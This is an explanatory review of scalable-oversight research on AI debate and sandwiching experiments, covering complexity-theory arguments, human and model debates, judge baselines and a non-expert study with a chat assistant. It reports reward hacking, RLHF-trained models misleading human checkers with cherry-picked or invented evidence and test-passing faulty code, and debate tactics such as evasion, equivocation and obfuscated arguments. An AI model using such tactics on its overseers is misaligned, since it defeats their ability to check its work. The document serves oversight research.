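# Debate and Sandwiching Experiments with Language Models

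## What debate and sandwiching experiments are

Debate and sandwiching belong to research on scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI systems effectively even when they are more capable than their supervisors. Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue over a question and a judge with less knowledge than either decides which is right. Sandwiching is a test in which non-experts try to get expert-quality results from a model with more knowledge than they have, and experts then grade the results. Researchers can test debate, or any other oversight method, by having the non-experts use it in a sandwiching experiment.

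### Training on approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI system does some or all of the rating, guided by rules that people wrote.

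RLHF rests on the assumption that raters recognise good performance when they see it, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out, and often they do. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based a research programme on the idea that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They also expected to reach domains too complex for people to evaluate directly, and proposed using already trained systems to help with evaluation there.

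Where raters cannot tell good output from bad, training can produce reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that breaks its own camera and is rewarded for detecting no trash, though the room is still dirty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal definition, in which developers can only train on a proxy for their true objective, and reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that score higher on the proxy and lower on the objective. Replacing the human raters with an AI judge does not remove the gap between proxy and objective, because the reward then depends on a judge with its own blind spots.

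In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real people. They used RLHF to train small models to answer questions about a long text and to write programs, then paid people to check the outputs, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Training with a general-purpose reward model raised approval by 9.4 percentage points for answers and 14.3 points for programs, but correctness barely changed in either case. With a reward model built for the question task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence and wrote faulty programs that still passed the checkers' own tests.

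The time limits matter because a patient reviewer would have caught more errors. For the programs, the researchers also deliberately chose a weak reward, passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that human checkers relied on such tests. The question-answering result is harder to dismiss because the reward there came from ordinary human judgments, and nobody had set out to train a misleading model.

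### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, approached the problem by sorting tasks according to what a human supervisor can do. Some tasks people can demonstrate. Others they can only judge, such as a robot's backflip. Harder still are answers with a flaw too subtle for a person to notice unaided. One could train a system to point out such flaws, but the alleged flaw might itself be mistaken, and then somebody has to point that out too. Followed to its end, this gives a contest between two systems, with five rules:

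1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so that one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. That would persuade the judge to choose Alaska, but Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. Alice would lose if she switched her answer to Hawaii, because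 Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

This debate follows a single line of argument, with each side choosing the point that most damages the other's case. It leaves out most of what could be said about the two places, which keeps it short enough for a person to judge. Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, but its practical value depends on a claim about people and arguments, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly, but in any domain where it fails, the game rewards the more skilful liar. They treated the claim as an empirical question, which later experiments try to settle one setting at a time.

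Those experiments usually simplify the game. Researchers pick a question with one right and one wrong answer, assign an answer to each debater, and report judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. Many also skip the training. For example, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) prompted existing models to debate. They cautioned that, under the theory, supervision is expected to be accurate only after the debaters have finished training against the judge. Results from prompted debaters are therefore indirect evidence about what such training would produce.

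"Debate" can also mean a different technique, "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a problem until they agree. It has no separate judge, and its usual purpose is to improve the models' own answers.

### The sandwich

Sandwiching comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra noted that the language model GPT-3 had absorbed a vast amount of text about illnesses and remedies, and could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, though, it continued whatever text it received the way a random internet user would. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice out of it, and how they would know that they had succeeded.

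She suggested placing the model between two groups of people, one less capable than it at the task and one more capable, and looking for ways the less capable group could reproduce the other group's judgments. She listed projects in programming, expert question answering and translation. In the translation project, people fluent in both English and French would first train a model, and people who barely knew one of the languages would then try to match the result.

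Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned sandwiching into an experimental design and illustrated it with a medical case. The three parties are clinicians, GPT-3 and a group of non-clinicians. GPT-3 has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, but also many claims that are outdated, debunked or made up by people online. The non-clinicians try to get only appropriate advice from the model. They may prompt, train or cross-examine it as they like, but they may not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature.

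That restriction makes the test informative. The non-clinicians stand in for everyone at a time when models outperform the best human specialists. If a doctor corrected the model halfway through, a good final score would only confirm that doctors can supervise medical advice. So the experts grade the work only after the non-experts are satisfied with it. Researchers can then use the grades to find mistakes before anyone acts on them, revise the method and run the test again. Bowman and colleagues hoped to eventually develop methods that work on the first attempt, without expert grading.

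In their own experiment, they relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. Kenton and colleagues also graded against fixed answers. An answer key makes experiments much cheaper but limits them to questions that someone has already answered.

### What to compare a debate with

Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict in 80% of debates. Whether that is impressive depends on how the judge would have done otherwise, and the studies use three main comparisons. In direct answering, the judge answers the question alone. In consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge for an answer that the researchers have assigned, and the assigned answer is wrong half the time. The judge can usually ask questions. Open consultancy differs in one respect: the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. (The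 term originally covered only consultants trained to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues dropped that requirement, and their looser sense is the one used from here on.)

The choice between the two kinds of consultancy can determine which method looks best. On questions with two possible answers, a judge who believes whatever the consultant argues scores 50% if the consultant's answers are assigned. With an open consultant, the same judge is right as often as the consultant is. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, such a judge would have scored 88% on questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% on text-only questions with nothing hidden, and 71% on questions that included images, because the open consultant chose the correct answer that often.

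A more discerning judge might accept 90% of true cases and 60% of false ones. With assigned answers, this judge scores 65%, the average of 90% and 40%, well above the credulous judge. But with an open consultant who is right on 84% of questions, the discerning judge scores 82% (0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 40%), slightly below the credulous one. True answers are so much more common here that the discerning judge loses more by rejecting some of them than it gains by rejecting some false ones.

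Researchers disagree about which comparison is fair. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a lone expert may be actively dishonest. The expert is assigned the wrong answer half the time, which also gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. Kenton and colleagues thought this even split probably made consultancy a weak baseline. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argued that when debate beats assigned consultancy, the result shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

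They also objected to open consultancy, because current models are mostly truthful, so a judge who always trusts a model free to choose its answer would outscore most oversight methods without overseeing anything. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) drew a different lesson, that researchers should check whether a method beats simply deferring to the model. That seems right for anyone deciding whether to use a method today. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy, and in everyday use the model generally picks the answer, as in open consultancy.

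Kenton and colleagues singled out how often the judge notices when the stronger model is wrong. For training, this rate is more informative than an overall average, which can hide it completely.

### Information gaps and ability gaps

An experiment also needs a judge that is weaker than the debaters. One option is an information gap, where the debaters can see something the judge cannot, such as a story. They quote from it, and software checks that the quotations are genuine. The other is an ability gap, where everyone sees the same material but the judge knows less or reasons less well, as when a small model judges a larger one on mathematics.

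Information gaps are easy to create and work even with a very capable judge. Michael and colleagues used fiction so that general knowledge would barely help, and in 91% of their debates the judge began with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer. But a judge who answers directly is then doing little more than guessing, so almost any honest help will seem useful by comparison. The gap also shrinks each time a debater quotes the story, and with unlimited time the debaters could read out all of it.

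Kenton and colleagues objected that hiding a text from the judge captures only a narrow part of the gap between people and superhuman AI, which is likely to extend to reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. The judge in these experiments can also rely on verified quotations as ground truth, while a judge who cannot follow a proof may have nothing comparable. Success in these experiments is therefore weaker evidence about expert disputes than the accuracy figure alone suggests.

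### The QuALITY stories

Many of the studies use questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts. Three quarters of the texts are fiction, mostly science fiction. Bowman and colleagues estimate that a typical story is about 5,000 words long and takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each question has four options and was written by someone who had read the whole text.

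Pang and colleagues identified difficult questions by giving one group of people 45 seconds with the text and another group unlimited time. If most people in the 45-second group answered a question incorrectly, it went into a hard subset, which holds about half of all the questions. When new readers with no time limit answered a sample of questions, the majority answer matched the answer key on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The best model tested in 2021 scored 55.4%.

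The dataset suits oversight experiments because researchers can limit what a reader knows by withholding the story or allowing only a few minutes with it. For debates, they usually keep the correct answer and one of the three wrong ones. Michael and colleagues used the wrong answer that careful readers had most often marked as the best distractor. They also warned that the public-domain stories are probably in the training data of large models. This is not a problem when a model plays a debater with full access to the text, but it could spoil an experiment in which a model plays the uninformed judge.

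In 2018, Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, but the debaters weren't yet capable enough because "unrestricted dialog models remain far from human performance". In their first experiment, the debaters instead revealed single pixels of an image to a simple classifier.

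## Experiments in which people or image classifiers stood in for language models

Irving and colleagues had worked out what debate could achieve between perfect debaters. They used the pixel game as a small test of whether the honest debater would still win when the judge was imperfect.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a debate can settle questions that its judge could not answer alone. To find out how hard those questions could be, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They allowed the debaters unlimited computation.

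A judge of this kind, working alone, can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If an adviser supplies a proposed solution, the judge can also settle questions in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If an opponent, Bob, may then reply to the adviser, Alice, she wins if she can make a statement that leads the judge to rule for her whatever Bob says. This allows the judge to settle harder questions, and each further exchange extends the range again. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, and they include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

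Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ shows why the judge needs to do so little work. A computer can quickly test whether any one number is prime, but there are about 10³⁰ numbers to test. In a debate, Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two smaller counts is also false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks one of the quarters, and they continue until, after a hundred halvings, a single number is left. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and test whether that last number is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win, because every count she gives is correct.

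The debaters, though, have a very hard task. Alice has to know the right count for any range that Bob might pick, and Bob has to know which half of a false count is wrong. The theorem assumes that they know these things and play optimally. Irving and colleagues offered the complexity results only as analogies, and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also needed the two debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar might tell lies that the other could not refute. Training one model to play both sides would meet this requirement.

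The theorem also assumes a judge who never errs, but people do. Irving and colleagues worried in particular about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have to argue from premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. In an unfamiliar field, the judge may have to check a step whose technical terms they don't understand. Some conclusions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence combined, which a debate that follows a single line of argument may not weigh properly.

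### Pixels and sentences as evidence

Testing debate directly required debaters that could think better than people at some task worth debating, and few such systems existed in 2018. Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters more information than the judge, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. It received no further training during the game, because that would have required the correct answers, which are not available in a real debate. Two debaters had access to the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one nonzero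 pixel each until the judge had six, or four in the harder version. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the one arguing for the false digit could choose misleading ones. The winner was the debater whose digit the classifier then scored higher.

The debaters had no training. A program chose each pixel by Monte Carlo tree search. For each move, it tried 10,000 continuations, checked the judge's verdict at the end of each, and favoured the moves that led to wins. In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit before play began. The researchers ran a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of the lies succeeded.

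| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar commits to a digit | Debate, liar does not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Without the commitment, the liar won whenever the classifier's top choice among all ten digits was wrong, so it could start by suggesting a 3 and finish by suggesting an 8. Most of debate's advantage then disappeared in the four-pixel game. When the honest debater also had to move first, it won only 51.0% of those games, barely more than random pixels achieved. The rule against switching matters because a debater who has to stand by one claim leaves the opponent much less to refute. Alice loses the vacation debate for the same reason if she changes her answer to Hawaii.

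The experiment compared debate with random pixels, not with pixels chosen by a single adviser, as in consultancy, so it cannot separate the benefit of competition from the benefit of having somebody choose the pixels well. The liar could also pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 especially easily, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels. Otherwise, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

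*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses games of this type mathematically. In its model, the debaters reveal true facts one at a time, and the judge draws the right conclusion from the facts revealed so far. If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, the honest debater can always lead the judge to the right answer by revealing all of them. With fewer turns, this is no longer guaranteed, and a debater can gain by confusing the judge or stalling. The MNIST debaters had too few turns, because two or three pixels can't show a whole digit.

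Language models in 2019 could pick quotations from a text but could not argue a case. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) used questions from RACE and DREAM, two sets of reading exams for Chinese students of English. For each answer option, right or wrong, an agent selected sentences from the passage to make a judge model as confident as possible in that option. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge and kept the most effective. Others were versions of BERT, an early language model, trained to predict how much a sentence would sway the judge.

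The researchers then had people act as the judge, showing them only the question, the options and one selected sentence. On RACE, which has four options, people chose the answer that the best agent was supporting 42.0% of the time, compared with 25% when they had no sentence. Sentences selected by other people were about as effective, at 41.6%. People chose the supported answer much more often when it was right. The agent's sentence raised the share choosing that answer from 52.5% to 74.6% when it was right, and from 15.8% to 31.1% when it was wrong. In another test, people could answer accurately after reading only the evidence for every option, which was about 20% of the passage.

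The agent that searched exhaustively for sentences that would sway the BERT judge convinced people less often (38.4%) than the agent that had only learned to predict those sentences (42.0%). Perez and colleagues suggested that exhaustive search sometimes finds a sentence that exploits a quirk of the judge model and means little to a person. This result is relevant to every later experiment with a model as judge.

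### Putting people in every role

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could talk freely and draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge saw only the rectangles, on a blank background, and each debater could reveal one pixel per game. In their illustration, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob replies that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. They keep narrowing the dispute until Bob has no plausible reply left and Alice reveals her pixel. One pixel each is enough because a debater who could refute a false claim about a colour by revealing the pixel, but doesn't, has in effect conceded the point.

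Honest players usually won these informal games, but Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, were suspicious of the result. A judge could ask each player to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. An honest player describing a cat can do that easily, while a dishonest player inventing a dog will struggle. Nothing suggests that an AI system would struggle too. Irving and Askell called such giveaways "tells" and recommended showing judges finished transcripts to reduce them.

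They still argued for running debates entirely with people, "rather than waiting for ML to catch up", because the question of whether people are good enough judges is about people. They thought the answer might decide whether debate works at all. Strong judges would use the arguments to get past their own biases, but debate would make matters worse if weak judges rewarded whichever debater played to those biases. There might therefore be a threshold of judging ability above which debate helps, and nobody knew whether people were above it.

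A useful test of debate needs questions with known answers and plausible wrong ones, debaters who know more than the judge, and a few facts that the judge can check. The full argument for the right answer should also be too long to fit in the debate, because otherwise the opponent hardly matters. Irving and Askell tried a few debates on theoretical computer science, in which debaters could point to short extracts from Wikipedia. In one debate, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know this and so never corrected the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

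In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a longer effort at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They first planned to collect free-text debates and have crowd workers judge the transcripts, but the workers rushed. The team switched to capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but the debates were still unreliable, even when judges spent about an hour on one. The team then gave up statistical comparisons with a baseline and set a stricter target for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. They wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small average improvement would not have shown.

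Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. In free-text debates, the dishonest side often avoided challenges by changing the subject. One dishonest debater, asked whether an answer would still hold if the ice varied in density, pretended not to understand and replied with a different question. Barnes and colleagues responded with a stricter format. Each debater set out a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with a single disputed claim. The judge decided the debate on the narrow claim left at the end.

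This stopped the evasion but gave dishonest debaters a new way to mislead, because short claims are ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, one debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill over. If it includes the trapped air, the displacement does not increase. When either half of the argument was attacked, the debater used the meaning that supported that half.

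The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the copy knows which claim will be challenged. If the copies answer consistently, the honest debater knows which half of the argument to challenge, and if they don't, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The human debaters could not be copied, so they agreed to go back and replay the debate whenever an opponent's answers seemed to have changed. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which is larger. In practice it seemed to help, but the evidence is qualitative. The team changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to exploit them, which is a good way to discover weaknesses but does not measure how often debate works.

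### Arguments too large to check

Under these rules, the judge had to accept a debater's argument if the other debater could not show a flaw in it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They reported that dishonest debaters could often exploit the rule by building a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

In such a case both debaters know that the conclusion is false. The honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that one of them must be. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. A judge who checks a few steps will find no errors in the correct argument and will almost never find one in the flawed argument. If one step in a thousand is wrong, for example, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

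Barnes and Christiano illustrated the structure with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be extremely hard to factor. An honest debater shows that it is not prime by using a reliable test that doesn't require finding any factors. The liar picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and is therefore prime. At least one of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater couldn't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano admitted that the example is artificial. A judge could learn that testing for primality is far easier than factoring, and would then distrust the liar's argument.

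The physics debates were harder to dismiss. In these debates, a liar could choose a sub-claim that would be true if their answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if their answer were wrong. The liar would argue for the sub-claim, argue that it implied the answer, and then do the same one level down. After enough repetitions, the liar was either defending something true or had collected enough false premises to support almost anything. Honest arguments about the same puzzles looked similar. One already had around 30 claims when less than half of it had been worked out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater on it.

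In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half of the range contains the lie because the theorem allows him unlimited computation, which real debaters lack. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive unless many steps failed. They doubted that many important decisions could rest on such arguments. Experts often know an answer through experience and a sense of the problem, which may not help them find the bad step in an argument built for a layperson.

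### Rules that limit obfuscation

Later theoretical work looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can still win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. For a long legal contract, a human rater might read only a small, fixed number of sentences. But the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that a person could in principle check from beginning to end, so the protocols don't help an expert who knows the answer but cannot write out such an argument.

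*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) changes what the second debater has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. Bob no longer has to find the flawed step. He can express a little doubt about every step, and if Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't beat him with better estimates. The protocol works fully only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments, but true ones may also fail.

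*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them meet this test. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one at random from her two thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one she misdescribed. If Alice had counted 50 papers out of 99, one mistake would be enough to overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

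With the same margin at every level, random checks have at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false argument three levels deep. A few hundred repetitions would almost certainly expose it, even if each claim split into 99 parts and the whole argument contained nearly a million. Honesty is also the best strategy on every individual question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about how human judgments work. This largely supports what Barnes and Christiano concluded from their physics debates, since robust arguments can be checked but an honest debater whose argument is actually fragile loses.

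Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, studied how much of a debate the judge needs to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed step and its two inputs. For a computation with a million elementary steps, this comes to about 23 bits, 20 of them for the pointer. More generally, for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the length of the input. The proof again assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so it does not cover cases where Bob cannot find the error.

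### Written arguments about stories

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a design fixed in advance with many judges, whereas the OpenAI team had kept changing its rules. The researchers took questions from a draft of QuALITY, each with the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for their assigned answers, supported by one to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, so those defending a wrong answer had a reason to mislead.

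The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds with the story. Some questions came with the story alone, some added quotations, and some added both quotations and arguments. Accuracy was lowest with the story alone and highest with the story and quotations, and adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. In a survey afterwards, workers who said they had read the quotations were more accurate. Whether they had read the arguments made no significant difference, and a quarter of the workers said they distrusted the arguments.

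Parrish and colleagues doubted that the time limit explained the result, because pilot judges had done about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. They thought it more likely that the arguments failed to help because the two writers had worked independently. Neither had replied to the other, so nothing showed the judge where the false argument was weak.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested this explanation. New writers added rebuttals to the existing arguments. The judges this time were the better half of 32 freelancers, and they had up to five minutes for each judgment. They could also abstain, and the payment scheme at first made this worthwhile if they were less than 60% sure.

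Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. When Parrish and colleagues raised the threshold for answering to 75% certainty, judges abstained more often, and after the rebuttals they were right 64.7% of the time with arguments and 66.7% without. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. Poor writing does not seem to explain why the arguments didn't help. Two people rated a sample of them above 7 out of 10 on average, with higher marks for those on the correct side. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate may not suit reading comprehension, though it might still help with highly technical tasks.

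The arguments had little to add in this comparison, because the judges without them had both the story and well-chosen quotations from it, and could often work out the answer themselves. (Michael and colleagues, who also used human debaters a year later, withheld the story from judges altogether.) The format also made lying easier than OpenAI's did, because each side wrote only one argument and one rebuttal, and the honest writer could not ask questions or insist on a reply.

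### What human debaters left untested

These experiments are direct evidence about human judges, because a person who misses an evasion by another person might well miss the same evasion by a model. They are weaker evidence about debaters. Irving and colleagues noted that people may tell the truth out of inclination, so they recommended assigning one player to lie. Irving and Askell added that few experts have practice constructing a misleading but consistent story. A model trained to win might lie much better than a physicist assigned to do so. It might also be a better honest debater, and rules such as cross-examination suit models, which researchers can copy exactly.

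Of these debaters, only the sentence-selecting agents of Perez and colleagues had learned from a judge's verdicts. The tree search in the pixel game had full access to the classifier, so it approximated how a fully trained debater might play, but it didn't test whether training would produce such a debater. Irving and colleagues worried that training could cycle between honesty and lying. Two models might learn to be honest, lose the ability to expose lies because neither was telling any, and then lose to whichever started lying again.

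Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argued that theorists had largely overlooked the same problem. Most earlier proofs concern debaters who already know how the judge will rule, while debaters in training have to learn this from the verdicts. In some of the cases they constructed, competing debaters cannot learn the right answers at all, although cooperating debaters could learn them with only a fixed number of mistakes. Wrong verdicts can also multiply mistakes. For any fixed number d greater than 1, there are problems that debaters can learn with d mistakes if every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. These are worst cases built for a proof, and they do not show how often a language model would meet them.

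## Non-experts answering hard questions with a chat assistant

By 2022, language models could hold a conversation and knew more than most people about some subjects, so researchers could run a sandwiching test with a real model in the middle. Bowman and colleagues ran the first one, using a deliberately simple method. They let non-experts chat freely with an unreliable assistant, then compared the results with how the people and the model each did alone.

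### The first sandwiching experiment

The assistant was a model with 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The AI company Anthropic had trained it with RLHF to be helpful in conversation. It often made mistakes on both of the tasks the researchers chose.

One task used MMLU, a collection of four-option questions taken largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The researchers expected the model to know many facts that the participants didn't, but to be poor at putting them together. The other task used QuALITY questions, each about a story, and gave participants five minutes, which was too short to read the story in full. The model received the whole story at the start of the conversation.

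Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without the assistant or a web search. They had to ask the model each question themselves, and they could reset the conversation, which cleared it from the model's memory but not from their screen. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-step scale from 25% to 100%.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
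|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, majority vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model did best when it reasoned step by step 20 times and gave the answer from the attempt its reward model scored highest. The majority votes gave more weight to confident participants. For QuALITY, the "experts" are readers without a time limit. The MMLU expert figure is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score.

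On both tasks, the average person with the model beat the model's best result by about 10 points. The size of that gap is uncertain because it rests on 100 questions and, for reasons explained below, four people per task. On MMLU, voting added almost 9 points when people worked alone but less than 3 when they had the model, perhaps because the model had led several people into the same mistakes. On QuALITY, by contrast, voting helped much more with the model than without it.

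The researchers also measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident people were and how often they were right. With the model's help, it fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but doubled from 6 to 12 on MMLU, where average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. The MMLU vote reached the maximum confidence on 84 of the 100 questions and was wrong on about 16 of those (19%).

### How people questioned the model

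On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Several asked for definitions and background before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, reset the conversation between questions, and looked for inconsistencies. The model readily accepted corrections, which helped when participants had spotted a real error but not when they had misunderstood the question.

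On QuALITY, people mostly used the model to find relevant passages. They asked it for a quotation containing the answer and then searched the story for it. Even when the model paraphrased, it usually included a name or an unusual term that they could search for. The model was less useful on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, and sometimes invented details to support a reading.

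The QuALITY participants could check the model's answers against a text it had not written. On MMLU, participants could check only whether the answers were consistent with their own knowledge and with each other, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Departures from the full design

Bowman and colleagues thought that the ban on retraining the model was a minor limitation, because if people can reliably get good answers by talking to a model, developers can use those answers to retrain it later. Using an answer key instead of experts has a less obvious drawback, which is that the experiment can't show how well the same model would have done under expert supervision.

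The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, to show participants which strategies worked and encourage them to try more. Someone supervising a model on a real problem gets no such feedback and has to decide unaided whether a method is reliable enough to use. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so participants do not seem to have learned much from the answers. They may still have learned within the first few questions how far to trust the model.

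The published results also leave out one of the five participants on each task. Working alone, one had scored 84% on MMLU, where the other four averaged 57%, and another had scored 89% on QuALITY, where the others averaged 49%. Both had beaten the model. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating but thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, respectively. A sandwiching test requires participants weaker than the model, so excluding them fits the design, but it also changes the averages by removing the people the assistant was least likely to help.

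### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Bowman and colleagues thought that the participants' questioning had contributed to their success. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and looked for evidence of this. On MMLU, however, participants sent more messages on questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on questions they got right (4.5), and they were most accurate when they sent none. Resetting the conversation was also associated with more errors. The difference in messages was larger in unpublished data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, where participants sent 5.8 messages on questions they got wrong and 3.6 on questions they got right.

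They suggested that many participants had simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Someone who does this can score higher than both the model alone and themselves alone without checking any of the model's output.

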